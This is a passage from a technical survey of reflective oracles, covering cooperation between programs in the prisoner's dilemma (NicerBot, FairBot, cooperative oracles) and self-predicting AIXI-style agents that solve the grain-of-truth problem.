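However, conditioning works only while the agent is uncertain about its choice. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* argues that a reasoner with perfect knowledge of its own decision cannot compare alternatives by conditioning. An expectation conditional on an event of probability 0 is undefined. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the axioms and the code of E may already determine the reply, so an agent that reasons for long enough could become unable to consider the other action. Christiano acknowledged that most people were not optimistic about conditioning, but he still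 considered it the leading contender. He hoped that working out the oracle version would show whether conditioning was acceptable, though he didn't know whether that version would add anything to using a halting oracle.

### Later attempts

Taylor and five others returned to the problem at the May 2015 workshop in Stanford. The *MIRIx Stanford report* defines an evidential equilibrium, in which each player does best given what its own action indicates about the others' actions. The definition gives other outcomes small probabilities that shrink towards 0, so that the conditional expectations stay defined. Suppose the players cooperate together with probability 1 − ε and defect together with probability ε. A player then expects a payoff of 0 if it learns that it cooperates and −9 if it learns that it defects, so mutual cooperation is an evidential equilibrium. Mutual defection is also one,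 because every Nash equilibrium is.

A commenter then showed that the definition was too permissive. It accepts an outcome if, for each alternative action, some response by the other player would leave the first player no better off. In the matching game, it therefore accepts an outcome in which the players always fail to match. They score 0, and a player who switched would still score 0 if the other player switched too. The report's author proposed a second definition, then added that it also seemed wrong. The participants had realised that correlated oracles would need a non-causal way of comparing actions, but they ran out of time before constructing one.

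The obstacle described in *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* is that a small change in an agent's policy can make the oracle's answers jump. Suppose two players with different programs each score 1 if their actions match, plus a bonus b for taking action 1. If b is below −1, both must take action 0, and if b is above 1, both must take action 1. Between those values there are three equilibria: both take action 0, both take action 1, or each takes action 1 with probability (1 − b)/2. That probability falls as b rises, so any rule that picks one equilibrium for each b must make the probability of action 1 jump at some value of b. An agent that tries to predict how a slightly different policy would affect the oracle faces the same problem.

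Allowing a shared random draw fills the gap, because the players can then mix the two matching outcomes in any proportion when b is between −1 and 1. A follow-up post, *finding reflective oracle distributions using a kakutani map*, proves that the set of equilibria then varies with the players' policies much like a continuous function. It suggests that players might be able to reason about how their policies affect the equilibrium, but it doesn't give a rule for doing so, and the construction still excludes exact copies.

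The later *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* sets out a subjectivist view, on which people have looked too hard for one right way to imagine a program giving a different output. It draws an analogy with probability theory, where people had to set aside the question of which beliefs are objectively correct before they could work out what makes beliefs coherent. If this view is right, the mask's failures don't show that it has a uniquely correct replacement.

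A comment under *usd1000 usd prize circular dependency of counterfactuals* describes two more radical alternatives. One is that counterfactuals don't exist. The other is that an agent's choice of policy should change what source code it expects to have. Applied to oracles, the second idea would avoid the false answers that masking creates, because an agent considering cooperation would imagine being a program that does cooperate. The agent would still have to decide whether its opponent's program would also be different.

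Kusum uses a technique similar to masking for a different purpose. It changes some of an ideal predictor's forecasts and keeps the rest, which produces a rival hypothesis about the data. It then bounds how badly the predictor can do by comparing its record with those of such rivals. The changed forecasts represent other ways the data might behave, not other choices by an agent.

*reflective oracles and superationality*, which grew out of an exchange with Taylor, replaces the imagined change to the oracle with a change to the players' programs. The players then shift their probabilities slightly whenever a small change by both would benefit both.

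## Programs that match their opponent, and oracles chosen for cooperation

Causal and masked agents both choose by comparing the payoffs of their two actions. A program can use the oracle more simply, to copy its opponent. After Stuart Armstrong proposed the players that shift their probabilities together, Taylor replied with a simpler program, NicerBot. NicerBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, such as 0.01, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent.

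### Acting with another program's probability

NicerBot matches its opponent's probability of defecting using only the oracle's yes-or-no answers. Suppose the opponent, a program M, defects with probability 0.7. NicerBot picks a threshold u at random between 0 and 1 and asks the oracle whether M defects with probability greater than u. The oracle answers yes whenever u is below 0.7, which happens 70% of the time. NicerBot defects if the answer is yes and cooperates otherwise, so it also defects with probability 0.7, without calculating that number.

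The oracle accepts only rational thresholds, but a number u picked uniformly between 0 and 1 has infinitely many binary digits, so the program cannot use it as a threshold. Wyeth and colleagues solve this by combining random bits with the halving search, which in effect compares M's probability with u one binary digit at a time. The program asks about the threshold 1/2 to get the first digit of M's probability, and flips a fair coin for the first digit of u. If the digits differ, the program outputs M's digit and stops. If they agree, it moves on to the next pair. Each pair differs with probability 1/2, so the program needs two rounds on average, and the chance that it never stops is zero.

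In binary, 0.7 begins 0.1011. The program outputs 1 if the first difference comes at a place where M's digit is 1. The chance of that is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.7.

Kusum states the general result that if a program can compute a probability to any precision with the oracle's help, it can also act with exactly that probability and halt with probability 1. NicerBot is therefore one of many programs that set their own action probabilities based on another agent's.

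### NicerBot against a copy and against others

Let p be the probability that NicerBot cooperates when it plays an exact copy. The copy has the same probability, so a consistent set of answers must satisfy

p = ε + (1 − ε)p.

Subtracting (1 − ε)p from both sides leaves εp = ε, so p = 1 for any ε above 0. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the oracle's answers imply that each copy cooperates with probability 0.9. Each would then cooperate with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.901, so the answers would be false. The same calculation rules out every other value below 1. The copies therefore cooperate under every reflective oracle, just as causal twins defect under every one.

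The two players don't have to be exact copies to cooperate. Suppose one NicerBot uses ε = 0.01 and another, with different code, uses 0.05. The first defects 0.99 times as often as the second, and the second 0.95 times as often as the first. Both can be true only if neither ever defects. A masked agent, by contrast, stops cooperating if its twin's comparison machine has an extra line of code that does nothing.

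Against a program that always defects, NicerBot cooperates only with probability ε. Its average payoff is −9 − ε, so with ε = 0.01 it gets 0.01 less than it would by defecting every time. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gets it 1 less than defecting would.

An opponent can't profit by cooperating less. If it cooperates with probability q, NicerBot defects with probability (1 − ε)(1 − q), and the opponent's average payoff is

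(1 − q) − 10(1 − ε)(1 − q) = −(9 − 10ε)(1 − q).

For any ε below 0.9, this is highest at q = 1. The best programs to choose against NicerBot are therefore those that cooperate with it, including NicerBot itself.

A causal agent, by contrast, defects against NicerBot. Its comparison machine overwrites the agent's action but leaves the oracle's answer to NicerBot's query about the agent's program unchanged, so defecting looks better by 1. NicerBot then nearly always defects as well, and the agent averages −8.9 when ε is 0.01. Taylor's masked agent does no better, because the mask changes only the oracle's answer about (E, 1/2), and NicerBot's query is about A, as the indirect predictor's was in Newcomb's problem.

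The size of ε also determines how NicerBot treats an opponent that cooperates slightly less than it does. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the opponent's probability of cooperating is always 0.001 below NicerBot's. The only consistent result is that NicerBot cooperates with probability 0.901 and the opponent with probability 0.9, and the opponent's payoff falls from 0 to −0.89. If the shortfall is 0.01 or more, cooperation collapses, so that the opponent always defects and NicerBot cooperates only with probability ε. With a smaller ε, NicerBot loses less against defectors, but cooperation collapses at a smaller shortfall.

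With ε = 0, the equation becomes p = p, and every value from 0 to 1 is consistent. Two exact matchers may cooperate every time under one reflective oracle, never under another, and 40% of the time under a third. An exact matcher never cooperates with a defector, but whether it does well against its copy depends on the oracle.

### Cooperation by simulation and by proof

A version of NicerBot also works without an oracle. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes the ε-grounded FairBot, an ordinary program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the resulting action. When two of these play each other, each simulated program may start another simulation, but it has probability ε of cooperating immediately instead, so the chain is about 1/ε programs long on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies that action,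 so both original players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. If ε were 0, the simulation would never end, but an oracle could still answer what the opponent will do.

Simulation is harder with three players because it may branch forever. If each program simulates both of the others, it starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average, which is more than one for small ε. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) avoids this by having each program work out a time step from a random sequence and simulate the others only at earlier steps. It does this for programs that share the random sequence and for programs that randomise independently.

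*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect, and this asymmetry rules out mutual defection. Exact matchers with a reflective oracle have no comparable asymmetry, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent for them. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it avoids NicerBot's loss of ε. Like NicerBot, it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. PrudentBot, from the same paper, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent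 would defect against an unconditional defector. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that proofs about an opaque program, such as a large neural network, may be infeasible. A proof-based FairBot and an ε-grounded one cooperate with each other, as discussed in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

### Agents that refuse some outcomes

Armstrong's agents look for outcomes that the players couldn't improve on together, which is a wider aim than matching. The basic agent uses the oracle to estimate both players' action probabilities, and shifts its own only when a small joint change would benefit both. The oracle's answers must remain true after any shift, so they can be consistent only where neither player shifts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a little more cooperation by both players always helps both, unless one of them already cooperates with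 certainty. At least one player must therefore always cooperate.

This makes the agent easy to exploit. Against an unconditional defector, the only consistent outcome is that the agent cooperates and gets −10. Armstrong therefore gave each agent an allowed region, a set of payoff pairs it will accept. If the outcome falls outside the region, the agent defects. The most modest region excludes only payoffs below −9, the amount the agent can guarantee itself by defecting.

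An agent can also ask for more. A player's gain is its payoff minus what it would get under mutual defection, so full cooperation gives each player a gain of 9. A tolerant agent might accept any outcome in which its own gain is at least a third of the other player's, while a greedy agent might insist on at least twice the other's gain.

- Two tolerant agents can agree on anything from a 3:1 split to a 1:3 split. Exact copies have equal probabilities of cooperating, so they both cooperate fully.
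- A greedy agent and a tolerant one can agree on splits between 2:1 and 3:1. The tolerant agent always cooperates, while the greedy one defects between 43% and 58% of the time.
- Two greedy agents can't both gain twice as much as each other. Their regions meet only where both gains are zero, so both defect and get −9.

Greed helps an agent against a tolerant opponent but hurts it badly against its copy. Armstrong observed that, in general, making an agent do better against some opponents seemed to make it do worse against others. NicerBot's region is roughly the set of outcomes in which it gains at least as much as its opponent. Two NicerBots are barely compatible, because their regions overlap only on the line of equal gains.

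Small joint improvements are not always enough to reach the best outcome. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. If both hunt hare, a slightly higher chance of stag makes both worse off, so Armstrong's agents may stay there. When both raise their chances equally, their expected payoffs start to increase only once each hunts stag more than 3/8 of the time. Armstrong could make an agent keep raising its probability beyond this point, but the agent would then get a low payoff against an opponent that always hunted hare.

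*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant 2017) opened a series of posts, written with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, that developed these ideas further. The group had started by looking for an improvement on NicerBot. They wanted an agent that cooperates with itself under every reflective oracle and that no opponent can exploit, even by ε. No program that responds only to its opponent's probability of cooperating can do both. To avoid all exploitation, such a program must never cooperate with an opponent that never cooperates, so mutual defection is consistent when it plays its copy.

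The second post of *Cooperative Oracles* replaces Armstrong's regions with fair sets. A player's fair set contains the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. Whatever the others do, the player must have at least one fair response. Any mixture of fair responses must also be fair, and the fair responses must vary with the others' behaviour in a suitably continuous way. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some outcome is fair to everyone. The procedure picks a Pareto optimum among these outcomes, meaning that no other outcome fair to everyone would benefit some player without hurting another.

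Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* supplied the principle behind these sets, which is that a player should accept less than its fair share only if its opponent also does worse than in the fair outcome. The bargaining post applies this to a milder prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For each unit that a player falls short of 1.1, it requires its opponent to fall 0.1 short of 0.8. So if the opponent cooperates with probability q, the player will cooperate with probability at most (23 + 40q)/70.

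If both players make this demand, the best outcome fair to both is for each to cooperate with probability 23/30, which gives each about 0.77 instead of the 1 from full cooperation. They lose only part of the gain from cooperation, whereas Armstrong's greedy twins lose everything because their demands clash. An opponent willing to accept the player's terms still does best by cooperating fully, which gives it 0.8.

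### Choosing among consistent answers

Fair sets and exact matching both allow several consistent outcomes, so a further rule is needed to select one. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle chosen by such a rule. Garrabrant treats every oracle machine as a player with a utility function, which could be written as a comment in its source code. For two exact matchers, a cooperative oracle should select p = 1.

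Every reflective oracle is Pareto optimal for all the players, so the natural rule of choosing a Pareto optimal one does not narrow the choice. The players include every possible program, and for each one there is another with exactly the opposite utility function. Any change that helps one player therefore hurts its opposite, so no change is a Pareto improvement.

One spectator is enough to cause this problem. Suppose two exact matchers play the prisoner's dilemma in front of a jailer who takes no action but gets the negative of their combined payoff. If the prisoners switch from always defecting to always cooperating, each gains 9 and the jailer loses 18, so mutual defection is Pareto optimal for the three.

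The third post of *Cooperative Oracles* removes the jailer's veto by considering who refers to whom. One player depends on another if its program or utility function refers to that player's output, directly or through other players. The jailer's utility depends on the prisoners' actions, but the prisoners don't refer to the jailer. A change is a stratified Pareto improvement for a player if it meets three conditions:

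- the player itself is better off;
- none of the players it depends on is worse off;
- every player that doesn't depend on it acts as before.

Switching from mutual defection to mutual cooperation meets the conditions for either prisoner. The jailer's loss doesn't count, because neither prisoner depends on the jailer. The last condition prevents an oracle from improving the outcome of one game by giving worse answers in an unrelated one.

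With finitely many players, an outcome that allows no such improvement always exists. The proof starts with a group of players who refer only to one another, and a Pareto optimum for that group among the outcomes fair to its members. With their actions fixed, the next step is to do the same for players who refer only to that group or to themselves, and so on until everyone has an action. The prisoners' actions are therefore chosen before the jailer's.

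But the rule is sensitive to trivial connections. A commenter proposed having the jailer choose one prisoner to receive a bonus of one ten-billionth of a unit. Each prisoner's utility now depends on the jailer's action, so all three belong to one group. The payoffs still add up to zero, and every outcome in which the prisoners cooperate equally often is optimal again. The post's author agreed that the prisoners should still ignore the jailer, and said the group working on the problem had not found a better definition of dependence.

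### An endless chain of players

The proof for finitely many players needs a first group to start from, but a reflective oracle covers infinitely many programs, and some of them may form a chain of dependence with no beginning.

The third post constructs such a chain with one player for every integer, including the negative ones. Each player tries to maximize its probability of outputting 1. It must use exactly half the previous player's probability if that is positive, but may choose any probability if the previous player's is 0.

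In one consistent outcome, every player has probability 0. In any other, there is a first player with a positive probability, and each later player has half the probability of the one before. Neither kind of outcome is optimal for everyone. Suppose player 5 is the first with a positive probability. Giving player 4 probability 1 instead benefits player 4 and leaves all the earlier players at 0. Player 5 may lose, since its probability is now 1/2, but player 4 doesn't depend on player 5, so the loss doesn't count. The start can then move to player 3 in the same way, and so on without end.

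The remedy is to accept outcomes that are arbitrarily close to optimal. An outcome is almost stratified Pareto optimal for a player if, for any finite set of players, some stratified optimum for that player matches the outcome as closely as one likes on that set. The outcome where everyone has probability 0 qualifies. If the chain starts at player −100 with probability 1, player 0 has probability 1/2^100, and no change can raise that probability without hurting an earlier player. Moving the start further back brings any given player's probability as close to 0 as one likes.

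This makes the definition weak enough to accept an outcome that any player in the chain could improve on. The post's defence is that players have only roughly continuous access to one another's behaviour, so an improvement should count against an outcome only if someone can point it out in a continuous way.

### What the existence proofs cover

The 2017 posts prove that an almost stratified Pareto optimum exists for any number of players, including infinitely many, if their fair sets are suitable. But the proof concerns the probabilities of actions in a game, not the answers of an oracle. Garrabrant planned to connect the two in a fourth post, but stopped the series because a co-author was turning it into a formal paper. When a reader later asked whether that paper existed, Garrabrant pointed to a 2018 post by another contributor, who writes as Diffractor.

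Diffractor extended the existence argument to oracles. The result is that some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for all players, and fully stratified Pareto optimal for the players in any finite group that refers only to itself or to other such groups. This covers most games that game theorists study. Diffractor sketched the weaker half of the argument but omitted the full proofs because of their length.

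A further theorem applies to finite games whose players always halt, query only one another, and have probabilities that vary continuously with everyone else's. For every consistent combination of probabilities in such a game, some reflective oracle makes the players act with those probabilities. If the combination is also Pareto optimal among the consistent ones, some cooperative oracle does so.

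Requiring continuity is restrictive. In Matching Pennies, a player that always picks the better side jumps from heads to tails as its opponent's probability of playing heads passes 1/2. The fair-set framework handles this jump by allowing the player any mixture at exactly 1/2. Diffractor tried to interpret this as the oracle's freedom to randomise when a probability exactly equals the threshold, but found that such randomising doesn't always produce every mixture.

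In Diffractor's counterexample, player A flips a fair coin, so the oracle may reply 1 to the question (A, 1/2) with any probability t. Player B asks this question. If the reply is 0, B makes move 3. If the reply is 1, B asks again, then makes move 1 if the second reply is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. Moves 1, 2 and 3 therefore have probabilities t², t(1 − t) and 1 − t.

With t = 1, B always makes move 1. With t = 1/2, it makes moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 25%, 25% and 50%. An even mixture of these two behaviours would have probabilities 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. Move 1 has probability 62.5% only when t is about 0.79, and the other two probabilities are then 16.6% and 20.9%, so no oracle makes B play the mixture. B's possible behaviours therefore don't form a convex set, as the fixed-point argument requires them to.

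The mixture fails because the oracle draws a fresh answer for each call. If it repeated its first answer, B would make move 1 with probability t and move 3 otherwise, and any mixture of the two would be possible. Diffractor also considered treating the freedom as a chance that the player never halts, which lets the oracle fill in the missing probability, but found this unrealistic for a player that does move. The link between games and cooperative oracles therefore remains unproved for many discontinuous players. Causal agents are an exception, because Fallenstein and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs corresponds to some reflective oracle.

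### Why selection cannot help causal agents

A cooperative oracle is still a reflective oracle, so it must predict each program's behaviour correctly. Garrabrant notes that the optimality condition only selects among consistent sets of answers, and that the programs still do what their source code specifies. The condition can help causal twins in the game where they score 1 for matching, because it rules out the answer r = 1/2 and the twins then match every time. It cannot help them in the prisoner's dilemma, where r = 1 is the only consistent answer.

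The table shows which probabilities of cooperation are consistent for several pairs of players in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Players | Consistent probabilities of cooperation | Outcome with a cooperative oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Two causal agents | 0 for both | Both defect |
| A causal agent and an exact matcher | 0 for both | Both defect |
| Two exact matchers | Any value, the same for both | Both cooperate |
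| Two NicerBots with ε above 0 | 1 for both | Both cooperate |

For exact matchers to cooperate with each other, each program must make its cooperation conditional on the other's, and the oracle must select the best consistent answer. NicerBot does not need the oracle to select that answer, but it loses ε against defectors.

Matching is also a rule for only one game. In Chicken, a driver who swerves gets 2, while one who goes straight gets 3 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. Diffractor wrote a separate rule for this game, under which two copies each swerve 5/6 of the time and average 25/12, slightly more than the 2 they get in the mixed Nash equilibrium. A causal agent, however, applies the same rule in every game. Diffractor looked for a conditional rule that was equally general and also took advantage of opponents that cooperate unconditionally, but did not find one. Garrabrant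 likewise left open how a player should decide what is fair to it.

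## Agents that predict their own actions along with the world

The agents so far have all known what game they were playing. The causal agent's designer gave it a world program W, and NicerBot had its opponent's program. An agent that has to learn what kind of world it is in must spread its beliefs over many possible programs and revise them as it acts.

Solomonoff induction is the standard idealized method for predicting a sequence of bits. Every program that could generate the sequence is a hypothesis, and a program k bits long gets a prior weight of about 2^−k, so simpler programs start with more weight. Each new bit shifts weight towards the programs that gave it a high probability. The forecast for the next bit is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts.

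This average can't do much worse than any single program in it. If a k-bit program gives a history probability P, the average gives that history at least 2^−k × P. If we count an event of probability p as log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, the average's total surprise exceeds the program's by at most k bits, however long the sequence runs. For example, if a 200-bit program generates the data, the average has at most 200 bits more total surprise than a predictor that uses that program from the start.

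AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000, is an agent built on this kind of prediction. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that read the actions and output percepts. AIXI considers every possible plan, averages over the percepts that might follow, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards count for less, so the total stays finite. AIXI does not predict its own actions, because it plans them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison of AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game.

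This separation causes problems when the world can interfere with the agent. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example suggested by Samuel Alexander. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's hardware and makes it misbehave. An AIXI robot would keep going back into these rooms, planning each time to behave properly, because it never learns to predict that the radiation will make it misbehave.

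The obvious remedy is to treat the whole history, action, percept, action, percept and so on, as one sequence and predict all of it.

### Why a single prediction fails without an oracle

Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that generate whole histories, including the agent's actions. It plans ahead as AIXI does, but predicts its percepts using a mixture of these hypotheses.

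An agent that predicts with the Solomonoff average may have no hypothesis that describes its own behaviour. The average covers infinitely many programs, some of which never output another bit. A computer can approximate it from below by running more programs for longer, but can't tell how far the approximation is from the true value. The agent chooses by comparing quantities built from these averages, so the programs in the mixture can't compute its behaviour. Giving the programs a conventional oracle doesn't help. Even if the oracle makes the old average computable, the agent now needs the average over programs that have the oracle, and Kusum notes that those programs can't compute the agent's forecasts either.

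Since the actions come from outside the hypothesis class, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. In their simple test environment, each percept copies the action before it. They adapt a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to prove that, for some sequence of actions, the joint predictor infinitely often gives the correct percept a probability below some fixed level less than 1, so its total surprise grows without limit. AIXI's predictor has limited total surprise on the same actions because the copying rule is one of its hypotheses.

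The adversary in this proof looks up the predictor's forecasts before choosing each action. It can make those forecasts worse because the joint mixture weights each hypothesis by how well it predicts both actions and percepts, so the adversary's actions affect which percept forecasts get the most weight.

Rescaling the predictor's probabilities partly fixes this problem. The Solomonoff average may give the two possible next bits probabilities that add up to less than 1, since some programs stop producing output. If it gives probability 0.6 to a 1 and 0.2 to a 0, we can rescale these to 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this correction at every step, the joint predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance.

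They also define another mixture, which scores each hypothesis only on how well it predicts percepts given the actions. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI's predictor or the joint predictor does.

The failure results don't prove that joint AIXI would behave badly. They depend on a sequence of actions that no program can compute, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI learns to act well in reasonable environments.

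### How the oracle puts the agent among its own hypotheses

With a reflective oracle, the hypotheses are oracle machines. Each one yields probabilities that add up to 1, because the oracle supplies the probability that would otherwise be missing when a machine runs forever. The remaining step is to show that the agent's own program belongs to this class.

The predictor first has to belong to the hypothesis class. It forecasts the next symbol by dividing the probability of the history plus that symbol by the probability of the history so far. If the prior weights add up to less than 1, a program may be able to approximate both probabilities only from below, in which case it can't approximate their ratio from below. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program Q that has access to its own source code. Q approximates the numerator from below. For the denominator, it uses the halving search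 to find the probability that Q itself, once the oracle has filled in its gaps, gives the history so far. The completed Q, written ξ, is a single hypothesis in the class and gives every history at least as much probability as the weighted average does.

Kusum's closure result covers whatever a program can build from such forecasts. If a rule computes new probabilities from the forecasts of any predictor in the class, the result is also a hypothesis in the class. The proof describes a machine that samples from it:

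1. It asks the oracle for each forecast, to whatever precision the rule needs.
2. It stores the answer in case the rule asks again, since the oracle may randomise and a second search could return slightly different digits.
3. It applies the rule and outputs 1 with exactly the resulting probability.

Suppose a rule takes k bits to describe and uses ξ's own forecasts to define a new hypothesis. Then ξ's total surprise exceeds that of the new hypothesis by at most k + C bits, where C is the same for every rule.

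This defeats the adversary. Under one rival hypothesis, each percept copies the action before it and everything else goes as ξ forecasts. The rival and ξ give the actions the same probabilities, so all of ξ's extra surprise comes from the percepts. If the rule and the constant come to 20 bits together, ξ can give the correct percept a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, because each such case adds at least one bit of extra surprise. This limit holds no matter who picks the actions or how.

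Kusum proves this kind of result for any computable rule that fixes only some of the bits. The result also holds for rules that give probabilities, which is still an open question for the rescaled Solomonoff predictor. A rule can also give only a range of probabilities, such as that the chance of a reward is always between 0.6 and 0.8. Again with 20 bits, the expected number of times that ξ's forecast misses this range by more than 0.1 is at most about 693.

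The agent must also choose between its actions. It can calculate the expected reward of each one to any precision, since rewards far enough in the future count for almost nothing. But if two actions have exactly equal expected rewards, a program that keeps calculating digits until one is larger will never halt. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use the same comparison as the causal agent, with expected future rewards in place of the two utilities, and let a single reply from the oracle decide. The agent's program then always halts, so it belongs to the class.

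The agent calculates its action from ξ, which is an average over all oracle machines, including the agent itself. This circularity causes no problem, for the same reason that the circularity between players' comparison machines causes none.

An agent like this has a grain of truth about itself, which means its prior gives positive weight to how it actually behaves. Kalai and Lehrer introduced the condition in 1993 for players in repeated games, who can learn to predict one another if each gives positive weight to the strategies the others use. It was hard to find a large class of strategies that also contained the best responses to beliefs about that class, and several theorems seemed to rule out such a class.

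One of these, due to Nachbar, assumes that every randomising strategy in the class has a deterministic companion, which only takes actions that the randomising strategy takes with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues give a strategy in the oracle class that has no companion. At step t, it queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite of the reply. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list, and at that step the two strategies are certain to act differently.

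### What the agent learns, and where

If the environment is also an oracle machine, the agent and environment together form one hypothesis about the whole history, and ξ gives that hypothesis positive weight. A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins then implies that, with probability 1, ξ's forecasts of the whole future, not just the next step, come to agree with the true probabilities. The agent therefore learns to predict its own actions the same way it learns to predict everything else.

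The agreement holds only along the history that occurs. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the right one would give 0.9, but the agent initially expects only 0.3 from the right lever. If it always pulls the left lever, its forecasts of what happens can become perfect, because it expects to pull left and receive 0.5, and it does. Its estimate of 0.3 is an off-policy prediction, a prediction about an action the agent never takes, so its experience may never correct it.

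Wyeth describes a case in which the gap closes. Something outside the agent's control, such as the radiation, sometimes changes the agent's action, and every action always has at least a fixed probability δ of occurring. If the environment, the agent and the interference are all oracle machines, the agent's estimates for every action converge to the correct values. With δ = 1/100, the agent would pull the right lever at least once in a hundred steps on average, learn that it gives a reward of 0.9, and start choosing it. Wyeth admits that the assumption builds in exploration that the agent would not have undertaken by itself.

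### Choosing one step at a time

A plan of AIXI's kind specifies what the agent will do in every later situation. Once the agent predicts its own actions, it has a forecast of its later choices as well, and the two may not match. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI drops the plan and chooses only the present action. It gives each action a the value

Q(a) = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | history so far, a],

where rₜ is the reward at the present step t, γₜ is the weight that the agent places on it, and ξ supplies the expectation. The agent takes the action with the highest value. The later rewards depend on later actions, but the agent leaves those to ξ's forecasts. Because the expectation is conditional on a, this is an evidential agent.

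The rule keeps the robot out of the contaminated room. Suppose that entering is worth 1 if the robot behaves properly afterwards and 0 if it doesn't, and that staying outside is worth 0.7. AIXI plans to behave properly, so it values entering at 1 and goes in. After some bad experiences, self-reflective AIXI predicts that it will misbehave in the room 40% of the time, so it values entering at 0.6 and stays outside.

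The agent still fails under some kinds of interference. If a fault always swaps actions 1 and 2, an agent that wants action 1 selects it and ends up performing action 2. This happens because the agent bases its choice on what would follow if action 1 occurred, not on what would follow if the agent selected it. An earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter handles this case by working out at each step what its true past actions were. Wyeth considers the newer agent's answer fairly reasonable, since a decision theory should identify the action we want when we have control. That may be a fair account of what to want, but the agent would still keep performing the wrong action.

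The rule can also make an agent reject a good plan. The agent predicts its later actions instead of choosing them in advance, so it may doubt that it will carry the plan out. A strong swimmer who reasoned this way might refuse to jump into the water for fear of not swimming once in it.

### Separate beliefs about oneself and the world

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) had already defined an agent that chooses one step at a time, for a different reason. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero search ahead for good moves, then train a model to predict the moves that the search found. The paper's agent, Self-AIXI, goes further and replaces the search entirely with predictions of its own actions. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

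Self-AIXI keeps one mixture over environments and another over policies, which are rules for choosing actions. It updates the environment weights only on how well each environment predicted the percepts, and the policy weights only on how well each policy predicted the agent's actions. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that the policy mixture will choose all later actions. It then updates the policy mixture on the action it took.

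The agent treats its present action as evidence about its later ones only if the formula updates the agent's beliefs about its own policy on that action. Suppose it gives equal weight to two policies, one that takes action 1 nine times in ten and one that takes it one time in ten. With the update, taking action 1 now raises the first policy's weight to 0.9, and the chance of taking action 1 again at the next step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Without it, the chance is 0.5 whatever the agent does now. One equation in the 2023 paper leaves out the update. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this omission would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal agent, and they think it was probably unintended.

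Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's, but they assume that the agent's own policy is one of the policies in its mixture. They give no example of a class of policies where this is true, and suggest adding the agent's policy to the class with some weight. But the agent calculates its policy from the mixture, so adding the policy changes the mixture and may change the policy. Wyeth and colleagues supply an example of such a class, which contains all the policies that oracle machines can compute. In a post announcing these results, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, Wyeth says that self-reflective AIXI drew on them before they were published. The convergence proof also assumes something about what the agent expects after actions it doesn't take, and the oracle doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds.

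*Unbounded Embedded Agency* argues that, with an oracle, it matters surprisingly little whether an agent has one joint mixture or two separate ones. The argument runs in both directions:

- An oracle machine can draw actions from Self-AIXI's policy mixture and percepts from its environment mixture. This combination is therefore one of ξ's hypotheses, and ξ gives every history at least a constant fraction of the probability that the combination gives it.
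- ξ's percept forecasts, given the history and the latest action, amount to an environment, and its action forecasts amount to a policy. Self-AIXI's mixtures include both, so their product gives every history at least a constant fraction of the probability that ξ gives it.

If the combination has weight 2^−30 in ξ, and each of ξ's two parts has weight 2^−40 in Self-AIXI's mixtures, then ξ's total surprise is at most 30 bits above Self-AIXI's, and Self-AIXI's is at most 80 bits above ξ's. The copying environment showed that the joint predictor without an oracle has no such guarantee.

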